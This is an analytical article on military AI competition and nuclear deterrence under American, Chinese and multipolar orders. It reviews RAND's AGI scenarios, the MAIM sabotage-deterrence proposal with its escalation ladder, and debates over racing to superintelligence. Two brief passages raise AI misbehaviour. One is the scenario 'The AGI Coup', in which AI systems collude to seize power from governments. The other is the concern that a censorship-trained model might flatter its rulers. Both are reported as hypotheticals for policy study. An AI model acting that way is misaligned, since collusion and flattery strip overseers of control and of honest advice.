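# Military AI competition and deterrence under American, Chinese and multipolar world orders

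## The three world orders and the meaning of stable deterrence

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, command, cyber operations, logistics or weapons. How eagerly states build it depends on the technology and on whom they fear. A country without an equal has different reasons to arm than a country with one strong rival, or with four. Analysts who write about AI and war therefore tend to assume, openly or not, some picture of the international order. The three most distinct pictures are American dominance, Chinese dominance, and a balance among several great powers. All three raise a question from the nuclear age, which is whether each state can still make anyone who attacks it lose more than they gain.

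### Counting great powers

Polarity is the number of states with great-power capabilities in the international system. In a unipolar order, one state is so much stronger than the rest that no other can balance it alone. A bipolar order has two great powers of roughly equal strength, each far ahead of all other states. A multipolar order has three or more great powers, none able to dominate the rest. According to the Munich Security Conference, multipolar systems usually have at least four or five great powers.

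Counting great powers is harder than defining the world orders, because scholars disagree about what makes a state a great power. Some require that it could put up a serious fight against the strongest state in an all-out conventional war. Others also require that it could sustain operations, unaided, in a distant region. Lind (2024) avoided choosing between these definitions by starting with the great powers on which historians broadly agree for the years 1820 to 1990. She then measured each one's economy and armed forces as a fraction of those of the leading state at the time (Britain, then the United States).

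| Measure, as a share of the leading state's | Middle half of great powers, 1820–1990 | Median great power | China in Lind's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45% | 27% | 130% |
| GDP × GDP per head | 8–28% | 15% | 36% |
| Military spending | 23–105% | 48% | 32% |
| Military personnel | 88–267% | 175% | 153% |

The GDP figures adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, which is why China's exceeds America's. Multiplying GDP by GDP per head corrects for countries whose economies are large mainly because they have many poor people. GDP per head by itself is a bad test, because many small rich countries score well on it, while the Soviet Union never exceeded 37 percent of the American level. Wealth alone is also not enough. Japan scored 32 percent on the combined measure in 1980, twice the median, but it spent only 6 percent as much as the United States on its forces and is not on the historians'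 list for those years.

Great powers, then, have rarely equaled the leader. Lind concludes that China is a great power and that no third state is, with Russia and India far short on military spending. Her cutoff is less strict than this suggests, because the range covers only the middle half of the historical cases, and a quarter of the cases on the agreed list fell below its lower end. According to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, the United States spent $954 billion in 2025, China $336 billion and Russia $190 billion. Wartime Russia therefore spent 20 percent as much as the United States, just under Lind's range and well above the 2 to 13 percent she found for middle powers. Germany and India, at 12 and 10 percent, still look like middle powers.

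National budgets also leave out alliances and technology. The 32 members of NATO accounted for 55 percent of world military spending in 2025, against 33 percent for the United States alone. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in clusters of AI chips in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. Private companies do most American AI work, so a government's strength in AI depends partly on firms it does not own.

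### Who leads, who can resist

An American-dominated world and a Chinese-dominated one have the same polarity, because each has a single great power at the top, but they differ in the order that the dominant power builds. In *The arrival of the multi-order world and its geopolitical implications*, Flockhart describes an international order as a group of states that cluster around a leader, follow shared norms and practices, and hold a common idea of the good life. She thinks analysts who only count poles see power and interests clearly but miss much about values and lesser states.

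In a world that the United States dominates, Washington and its allies write most of the rules on trade, finance and technology. China and Russia can refuse to follow these rules and can threaten nuclear retaliation if attacked, but neither can match American power across all regions. Alliances are long-lasting and unequal, with the United States offering protection and its allies offering territory and political support. Parts of this order already exist. The Munich Security Conference counts at least 128 American bases in more than 50 foreign countries, and the dollar remains the main reserve currency. But a country with the power to lead can choose not to. Flockhart interprets the Trump administration's conduct in 2025, including its tariffs and its territorial threats against Canada and Denmark, as a voluntary retreat from leading the order that the United States built.

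A Chinese-dominated world is harder to picture. The closest description of how it might begin is in *International*, a two-decade outlook from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, written before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. US intelligence analysts expected Beijing to seek deference from its neighbours on trade, resources and territorial disputes, to press American allies to restrict US bases, and to keep rival coalitions from forming. Infrastructure, software platforms and exports of surveillance technology would tie other governments to China. The analysts also expected China to have naval bases abroad but to make few large troop deployments. They foresaw Chinese dominance in Asia and only greater influence elsewhere, so extending their forecast to the whole world is a large step. In that wider order, Beijing would set the rules, and its partners would be bound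 more by economic dependence than by mutual defence treaties. The United States, still nuclear-armed, would be the state best placed to resist, perhaps with Japan and India.

In a multipolar world no state can set the rules for everyone. Great powers bargain over the rules, or each runs its own region, and smaller states can more easily play them off against each other. Flockhart cites the 35 states that abstained from the UN vote condemning the invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, and the way India, Brazil and South Africa have avoided taking sides since. Alliances would be looser and partners easier to change. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* recommends that the United States prepare for such a world by working through two-country and small-group arrangements and by pushing allies to take more responsibility for their own defence. With more partners to choose from, states would also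 be less sure who would fight for whom, though scholars dispute whether that makes war more likely.

None of the three orders covers a bipolar order of the United States and China, which many analysts think is closest to the present. Johnson (2019), in *The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?*, asked whether rivalry over AI would produce one. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, repeats that America and China are the world's only great powers. Others, including the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, think the world is still neither bipolar nor multipolar. The public is also divided. In the Munich Security Conference's polling, about a third of respondents saw continued American dominance, a third saw two dominant powers, and a quarter thought other countries also had strong independent influence.

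The bipolar order is best grouped with the multipolar one when comparing incentives, because bipolarity is the smallest case of rivalry among several powers. Two states are enough for an arms race or a panic in a crisis. A third adds shifting alliances and another problem, since forces large enough to deter two rivals together will look excessive to each of them separately.

### What deterrence requires

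Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Suppose an attacker hopes to gain G and believes that retaliation causing losses L will follow with probability p. In the simplest model, the attacker holds back when p × L is greater than G. The threat need not be nuclear; an island that can sink an invasion fleet also deters. The threat need not be explicit either. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) compares a promise to "fight" for American rights in Berlin with Robert McNamara's more explicit statement that the United States could destroy the Soviet target system even after a surprise attack.

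McNamara was describing a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, explained why merely owning nuclear weapons does not provide it. A journalist had written that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that, even with the bombers dispersed and in strong shelters, the chance of any one surviving an attack on that scale was about one in a million. The threatened cost was enormous and the probability of paying it close to nil. By his account a retaliatory force has six hurdles to clear:

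1. operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make and communicate the decision to retaliate;
4. reach enemy territory;
5. get through active defences;
6. destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation.

Missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles are the usual answers to the second hurdle, because an attacker has to find them first.

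A crisis is more dangerous when nuclear forces might not survive an attack. Crisis stability is the condition in which no side gains by striking first during a crisis. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw that fear of being struck first can be a reason to strike first. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister Lin Biao put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. Dispersing weapons during such an alert protects them, but it can look like preparation for an attack and makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Acton thinks that a frightened government is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons, to scare the other side into backing down, than to attempt a disarming strike. He also warns that Cold War analysts concentrated on missile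 accuracy and silo hardness because they could measure these, and that their models left out emotion, bad advice and misperception.

Arms-race stability is the condition in which no side gains much by building more or newer weapons. Early in 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike in the summer of 1961. Fear for the survival of his forces appears to be one reason he sent missiles to Cuba and approved a large build-up of long-range weapons. Acton treats crisis stability and arms-race stability as the same problem on different timescales, because a state that feels vulnerable can launch or go on alert within hours, move existing weapons within months, and build new ones over years.

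The security dilemma explains how such races start between states that want only safety. Steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses the British and German navies before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its sea lanes open and saw any German fleet as a threat of invasion. Its foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw no matching danger to Germany, since "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". The Germans noticed that the same British fleet could seize their colonies and trade. Jervis adds that the dilemma weakens when a state can survive being cheated or surprised, because it can then wait to see what the other side does. Secure retaliatory forces let a state wait in this way.

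A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. A standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, years before Iraq could have had a nuclear weapon. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, might tempt states into preventive war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival.

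### Where AI touches deterrence

Much military AI has little bearing on deterrence. Software that schedules aircraft repairs or routes fuel makes an army cheaper to run and may shift the conventional balance over years, but it does not affect a rival's ability to retaliate. The search for hidden forces bears most directly on deterrence. Programs that sift satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound could help an attacker locate mobile launchers and submarines, making it harder for them to survive an attack, Wohlstetter's second hurdle. That would favour counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems. AI-assisted cyber attack bears on the third hurdle, because a government that cannot trust its communications cannot be sure that an order to retaliate would arrive.

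Faster analysis and planning could stabilise deterrence by giving leaders more minutes to think, or destabilise it by convincing them that the other side will act within minutes and that they must too. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval, affect conventional deterrence first, because they change the losses that an invasion or a defence would involve. They also affect nuclear deterrence if they can hunt nuclear launchers or shoot down incoming missiles.

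AI research can disturb deterrence before it produces any weapon. If AI speeds up AI development, a government may fear that a rival will reach superintelligence (AI far beyond humans in nearly every field) and gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. That fear gives the government a motive for preventive attack whether or not the advantage is real. Experts disagree about how real it is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) presents competing views on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. RAND (2026) also separates the race to develop AGI from the race to turn AI into military power, in which a country could do poorly even if it won the first.

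### Scenarios and their limits

Nobody can observe a Chinese-dominated world with superintelligent AI, so much of the writing on these orders takes the form of scenarios, which are detailed pictures of possible futures under stated assumptions. In the common version of the method, which planners at the oil company Shell made famous in the 1970s, analysts choose two very important factors whose outcomes they cannot predict. They give each factor two values, cross them in a grid, and describe the world in each cell.

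A suitable first factor, drawn from Segal, is whether the gap between AI leaders and followers will last. It could widen permanently if frontier AI continues to need vast amounts of energy, chips and money, and if AI learns to improve itself. Otherwise, followers may catch up. The second factor might be whether nuclear forces remain hard to find.

| | Nuclear forces stay hidden | Nuclear forces become easy to find |
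|---|---|---|
| One state's AI lead widens | The leader has the upper hand in conventional war but still fears retaliation | The leader could disarm its rivals, who may attack before it can |
| Rivals keep pace | Each can retaliate, and competition moves to conventional and cyber weapons | Each could disarm the other by striking first |

Spelling out the scenario in the top right cell shows which assumptions it depends on, so readers can dispute them individually. The leader has to turn better models into deployed sensors and missiles before rivals respond with decoys, more submarines or orders to launch on warning. The rivals have to see the danger in time to act on it.

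The grid does not show which cell is most likely. The factors are a matter of choice, and four boxes of equal size do not represent equal chances. Each event added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. A scenario with five uncertain steps, each 70 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about a 17 percent chance of coming true as written. Judging how likely each step is requires evidence from outside the scenario, such as the record of past rivalries or tests of whether sensors can find a submarine.

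## Scenarios of a world led by the United States

### RAND's eight futures

A country that built AGI well before anyone else might turn its lead into dominance. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes how this could happen for the United States and how it could go wrong. Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers, including some former officials. The study presents eight short scenarios, each followed by its assumptions. Pavel and colleagues preferred scenarios with a large impact to likely ones, because even a small chance of catastrophe can be worth preparing for.

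The stories differ in how many actors build AGI and in who gains from it.

| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

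These two factors affect each other. Cheap training would make it hard for any one country to keep AGI to itself, while export controls on chips would concentrate development among fewer developers. The table also has no column for a world in which America and its rivals both gain on everyone else, so it lists "Cold War 2" under gains for adversaries, although that scenario describes two roughly equal powers.

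Pavel and colleagues warn that they interviewed mainly AI experts, who may have steered them towards technical questions. Their scenario of American dominance includes almost nothing on how armed forces would absorb the new technology. They also found so little theory on the subject that they drew on statements from industry and journalists. A year later, the Washington think tank CNAS reported in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that there was still comparatively little rigorous study of AGI's effect on US-Chinese competition.

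### "The New '90s"

In "The New '90s", American companies build the first AGI in close partnership with their government. The technology is much better at finding security holes in software than at fixing them, so the government decides that spreading it widely would be dangerous. It takes direct control of AGI development and decides which countries get access. Foreign developers reach AGI more than a year later and need years longer to put it to use. Meanwhile, American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, the economy booms, and the armed forces benefit from each advance.

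A one-year lead in AI could matter a great deal if AI took over AI research, though it would matter little if technology kept advancing at its usual pace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) estimate in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into one year. A country twelve months behind would then face systems ten years ahead of its own, measured at today's pace of progress.

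The scenario depends on several assumptions all being true, including that AI favours attack. If defences kept pace, Washington would have less reason to hoard the technology, and the outcome would look more like "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads". In that story, AGI spreads among the United States and its allies, and cheap defensive tools protect them against hackers.

The scenario also requires the United States to be able to build AGI largely by itself. It now depends on Taiwanese factories for the most advanced chips and on Japan, South Korea and others to help keep chips from China. If American chip production grew less than in the scenario, Washington would have to share decisions with these governments.

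The United States would then have to protect what it had built, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Pavel and colleagues suggest that chip controls, strict cybersecurity or a lack of alternative methods might hold rivals back. If all of these failed and AGI stayed expensive, the result would be "Cold War 2", with America and China roughly level. If they failed and AGI became cheap, criminals and small states would have it too, as in "The Wild Frontier". In 2025, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in the Perry World House and RAND volume that the leading companies were far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their models.

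Even if the United States guards its lead in AI well, it might become richer without becoming dominant. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that a fast follower could get most of the benefits of AI without the cost of going first.

An American-led world also depends on American AGI doing what its owners want. Otherwise, the result is "The AGI Coup", in which AI systems work together to take power from governments. The public also has to keep trusting the state as machines take over jobs. In "Authoritarian Advantage", unemployment and unrest at home drain the government's resources, and America withdraws from the world just as its technology should be making it stronger. Finally, rivals have to be too weak to prevent an American-led world.

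Pavel and colleagues concede that history offers only weak parallels, such as the 1990s and Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution. American primacy in the 1990s followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, so it is poor evidence that a country can become dominant by out-inventing a rival that has not collapsed.

### The case for seeking the lead

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, delay its rivals' access to them, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He wanted the coalition to "achieve robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman 2024), referring to the year the Soviet Union fell apart and left the democracies without a serious challenger.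 The physicist Max Tegmark thought the plan would damage American security. According to his essay *The AGI Entente Delusion*, some supporters privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put more weight on the danger of coming second. In *Situational Awareness* he wrote that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and he feared that a dictatorship that got it first could make its rule permanent. He also argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" on safety. A country well ahead could use some of its lead to make the technology safe, whereas one with a close rival could not risk the delay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes and disputes this argument. Aschenbrenner thought Washington could then set up an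 international safety regime from its position of strength.

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and still favoured using it to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". His main worry about autonomous weapons and AI strategic advisers was that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a swarm of drones controlled by a handful of officials removes that check. In his review *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, which suggests that Amodei has qualified the entente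 but not dropped it.

### What the leader and its allies would want

A country in this position would want to stay ahead, and restricting chips is the obvious way to do so. Thieves can copy a model in an afternoon, but they need large numbers of chips to run it at scale. Brundage expected America's rivals to be close behind in any case, and limited mainly by their computing power. Yet companies want to sell chips to China, and Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions.

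Cost also makes direct government control harder. When Pavel and colleagues compared the figures, the US government was spending about $4.5 billion a year on AI, while Microsoft alone planned to invest $80 billion in one year. Private investors put up such sums because they expect to sell the results widely, so a government that restricted AGI for security reasons would have to provide much of the money itself.

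How fast the leader would put AI into its armed forces is harder to say. If Aschenbrenner is right, a secure lead would let it wait, but a lead that may not last is a reason to use new weapons while they still give an advantage. The closest evidence comes from AI companies. Brundage reported that they used to hold finished models back for months, and that by 2025 they were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Better testing methods may explain part of the change. He also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. However, these companies were close rivals, and a state more than a year ahead would be under less pressure.

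Allies would gain protection and early access to the technology. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", American and European regulators agree on common rules, so companies can sell AI in both markets while the coalition denies it to adversaries. But allied chip makers lose Chinese customers. Pavel and colleagues think such conflicts of interest could break up the coalition, which cannot control chips without its members' cooperation.

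That need gives allies some influence, which they would lose in "The New '90s" once America could make its own chips. It could then decide alone how much AI to share and what to ask for in exchange. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, expect AGI to intensify competition and coercion among nations, and say it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. A European government that took this seriously would have reason to build some AI capacity of its own, even while relying on American protection. Allies that host chip factories or large data centres would also have to consider that a rival might attack those sites.

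### A rival's reasons to strike

"Mushroom Cloud Computing" is a RAND scenario about how China might react to an American lead in AI. Chinese leaders see the lead as a military threat that grows with time. Chip controls keep them from catching up, and they fear economic strangulation and a loss of control at home. Waiting may leave them permanently weaker, so they decide to take a large risk now, perhaps by threatening military action against Taiwan.

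Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan in 1941. The Japanese government was under American sanctions and believed it was surrounded. It attacked Pearl Harbor despite its military disadvantages because it preferred war to decline. Measures meant to weaken a rival can thus give it a reason to attack sooner. The comparison has limits, as Pavel and colleagues recognise, because China has nuclear weapons and depends heavily on world trade. An attack would harm China more than it harmed Japan, and China can survive being second to the United States while its nuclear forces remain secure. Its position would resemble Japan's only if AI seemed likely to neutralise those forces.

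Two other precedents in the study are weaker. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, show that states take risks to stop a rival from developing a technology. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The story also ends early, with a threat to Taiwan, although it belongs to the category in which AGI development halts. A war there could slow AI everywhere, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. It would slow China's own AI too, so an attack makes sense for Beijing only if it is already losing access to those chips. If China could build AGI without them, Pavel and colleagues expect a world with several AGI powers, and probably no war over Taiwan.

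### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rivals may be able to stop a leader without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes that great powers deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

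Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the technology. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it would let the country dictate to the rest. They distinguish two degrees of power. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have far better drones, or cyberweapons that could wreck a rival's infrastructure, but it would still fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer fear retaliation, perhaps because it could find every missile submarine or shoot down every missile. They expect other great powers to act before any state gets that far.

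Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. espionage against AI developers' messages, devices and buildings;
2. covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, spoiling its training or making chips fail more often;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

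Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be very hard to protect an AI project from sabotage. Building a data centre underground might take three to five times as long and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites would easily find the compound and that China would not wait for the project to succeed.

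Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could overlook. Sabotage has to come earlier, while the target still looks like a research project, and a government that waits for proof may wait too long. Under MAIM, states are in effect threatening preventive attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover, but it also makes sabotage a poor warning. A developer whose training run fails may blame a bug and start again, having learned nothing about a rival's resolve.

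Karl Mueller of RAND, who co-wrote a commentary on the proposal, argues in the Perry World House and RAND volume that a country can deter attacks on its AI projects by threatening to retaliate, but only if it can tell who attacked. It would be obvious who launched a missile strike, but might not be clear who was behind a hack or an assassination. Deniable sabotage could therefore become common without stopping anyone.

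Rendall and colleagues doubt the threat. They are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over an activity that looks harmless. But they allow that if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers partial answers. Governments could tell each other in advance which acts belong to which step of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They could build data centres far from cities. They could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. These inspections matter because without them a saboteur cannot easily tell an attempt to build superintelligence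 from the training of a company's next chatbot. States would have to agree to them before a crisis.

Mueller has since helped to develop an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than stake its safety on winning the race or hold AI back. If this worked, coming second would be less dangerous, and there would be less reason for racing or sabotage.

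### Arguments over racing

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing to build superintelligence, but argue that those premises make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and governments know this, a US project to build it threatens China's survival and gives China reason to attack the project or steal from it. The United States loses its lead if the spying works, but security tight enough to stop it makes an attack more likely.

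A decisive advantage also requires a sudden jump in AI capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. But a sudden jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. If the Americans did keep control, the few people in charge of a system stronger than any army would have the same advantage over their own country as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

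They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the argument only works in this order.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, so inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both states from racing.

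The result depends on the numbers, which are only illustrative. Katzke and Futerman themselves treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of 0, each side must be at least 72 percent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Aschenbrenner's supporters could accept the model and put in figures like these. Katzke and Futerman also say a government would build superintelligence if it expected a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and a 20 percent chance that China would build it otherwise.

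Katzke and Futerman argue that a project of this kind would be detectable because it needs enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They also argue that it differs enough from ordinary AI work for a treaty to cover it without covering that work. They add that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make such a treaty harder to verify.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They warn that America could lose a race, that the race could lead to war, and that humans could lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that governments understand what is at stake. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not start a preventive war over it, but they will also neglect to make it safe.

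Rendall and colleagues also question whether the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to get there first, and neither country has been as secretive as the rivals in the nuclear arms race were. They think that American companies and officials have done most to spread the idea of a race, and that China might start racing if it came to believe them. China's public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, so both their view and the claim that China is racing are uncertain.

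They argue, against Aschenbrenner, that a lead helps safety only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. He also has to assume that China would let the United States finish, and then accept American terms or submit to disarmament. They recommend sharing safety research instead, even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accident on either side would have harmed both.

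Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, disagrees with them about speed. In her chapter for Perry World House and RAND, she argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments cannot tell how advanced their rivals are. Satellites can count missile silos, but much AI progress is hidden in private code and data, and a state that cannot judge a threat tends to assume the worst. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more visible transition to AGI would shorten the dangerous period. AGI might then help to prevent wars by predicting, for example, how a rival would interpret a blockade.

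Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. Governments would have to see one another's test results and use of computing power, and she accepts that a country hoping for a temporary edge might hide this information. A leader seeking dominance would have that motive, and "The New '90s" relies on tight security. Better information could also make an attack more likely. If China knew that it was a year away from permanent inferiority, it would have a stronger reason to strike than if it were unsure.

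Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, in the same volume, expected AI to do almost all computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short even without further acceleration, and going faster would mainly leave less time to make the systems safe.

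## Scenarios of a world led by China

### RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage"

In "Authoritarian Advantage", one of RAND's eight futures, China comes out ahead mainly by using AGI more widely, whereas America wins in "The New '90s" by building it long before anyone else. Pavel and colleagues suppose that AGI suits governments with centralised control, because they can introduce it quickly and contain the disruption that follows. In this scenario, automated surveillance maps personal relationships and lets the police single out dissidents with almost no errors. China's investment in industrial robots pays off, and machines take over low-skilled work. Beijing then gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power.

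In this scenario, the United States causes some of its own troubles. To stop depending on Chinese factories, it puts up trade barriers and brings manufacturing home, which raises costs, slows growth and strains relations with allies whose economies are tied to China's.

The scenario assumes that a dictatorship can outperform market economies. Many Western thinkers feared this of Soviet planning during the Cold War, and by 1991 they had plainly been wrong. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could process enough information to run a large economy, which Soviet planners could not do, and could give rulers the honest advice that subordinates are often afraid to give. Such advice would require AI that is both loyal and truthful. In "The AGI Coup", however, they imagine systems that are neither, and a model trained to respect censorship might flatter its rulers much as officials do.

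The scenario's industrial claims have better support. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. In *Two Loops* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment, partly forced by American chip controls.

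Pavel and colleagues class this scenario as a future with a single AGI developer, but little in it requires China to be the only country with AGI. They also say almost nothing about armed forces. The United States pulls back from the world without a crisis over Taiwan or a test of its alliances, and they never mention its nuclear weapons.

### OpenAI's four scenarios

OpenAI's *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, by Sam Brannen of the company's Intelligence & Investigations team, gives a more detailed account of how China might take the lead. It describes four futures that could arrive within two years. They depend on computing capacity and on how widely people and businesses adopt each country's AI. DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race* reports that OpenAI's original chart measures both factors from the American side.

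| | US computing growth slows | US computing growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| US leads in adoption | **The US Standard:** Chinese models lag, and trust and alliances carry American AI abroad | **America's AI Century:** the US fixes its infrastructure bottlenecks and pulls ahead in models and adoption |
| China leads in adoption | **Global AI with Chinese Characteristics:** China leads in models, chips and adoption | **China's AI+ World:** China wins customers through cost, customisation and scale |

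China leads in both scenarios in the bottom row, so in this grid adoption determines who wins and computing power determines how complete the victory is. "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics" requires relief from export controls, Chinese technical breakthroughs, and an American economic slowdown. "China's AI+ World" requires much less, since China becomes the preferred supplier for a growing number of countries even as American companies keep building data centres.

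Brannen names three things to watch: China's progress on computing power, each country's share of foreign markets, and adoption at home. OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front* provides some evidence on foreign markets, reporting that the start-up Zhipu AI is offering AI systems to foreign governments. OpenAI competes in that business and would also profit from the American building programme that its scenarios recommend, and it gives no probabilities for those scenarios.

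Chips are the main obstacle to a complete Chinese lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. A smaller total matters less if one project gets most of it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent, and China's as a whole at about 15 percent. It considers a scenario in which Beijing puts 10 of China's 15 points into one national project. That would match a leading American company, but the paper still expects China to trail by three to six months. On these figures, "China's AI+ World" is considerably more plausible than Chinese leadership in everything.

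### From market share to military power

A country can sell cheap AI to half the world without getting a better army. Jacob Stokes, in his CNAS report on AGI and the superpowers, treats converting AGI into power as a separate step that could fail. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives.

Anthropic comes closest to describing that step. In the second of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, which is near parity rather than Chinese dominance. The Chinese government pushes AI into the economy and the armed forces faster than Washington does, which shifts the balance of power. Its military hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and could disrupt it in a crisis. Anthropic thinks a government could field a new capability, such as better coordination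 of drone swarms, within weeks. That is plausible for hacking tools but much less so for weapons that need factories, trials and trained crews. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it had reason to make the scenario alarming.

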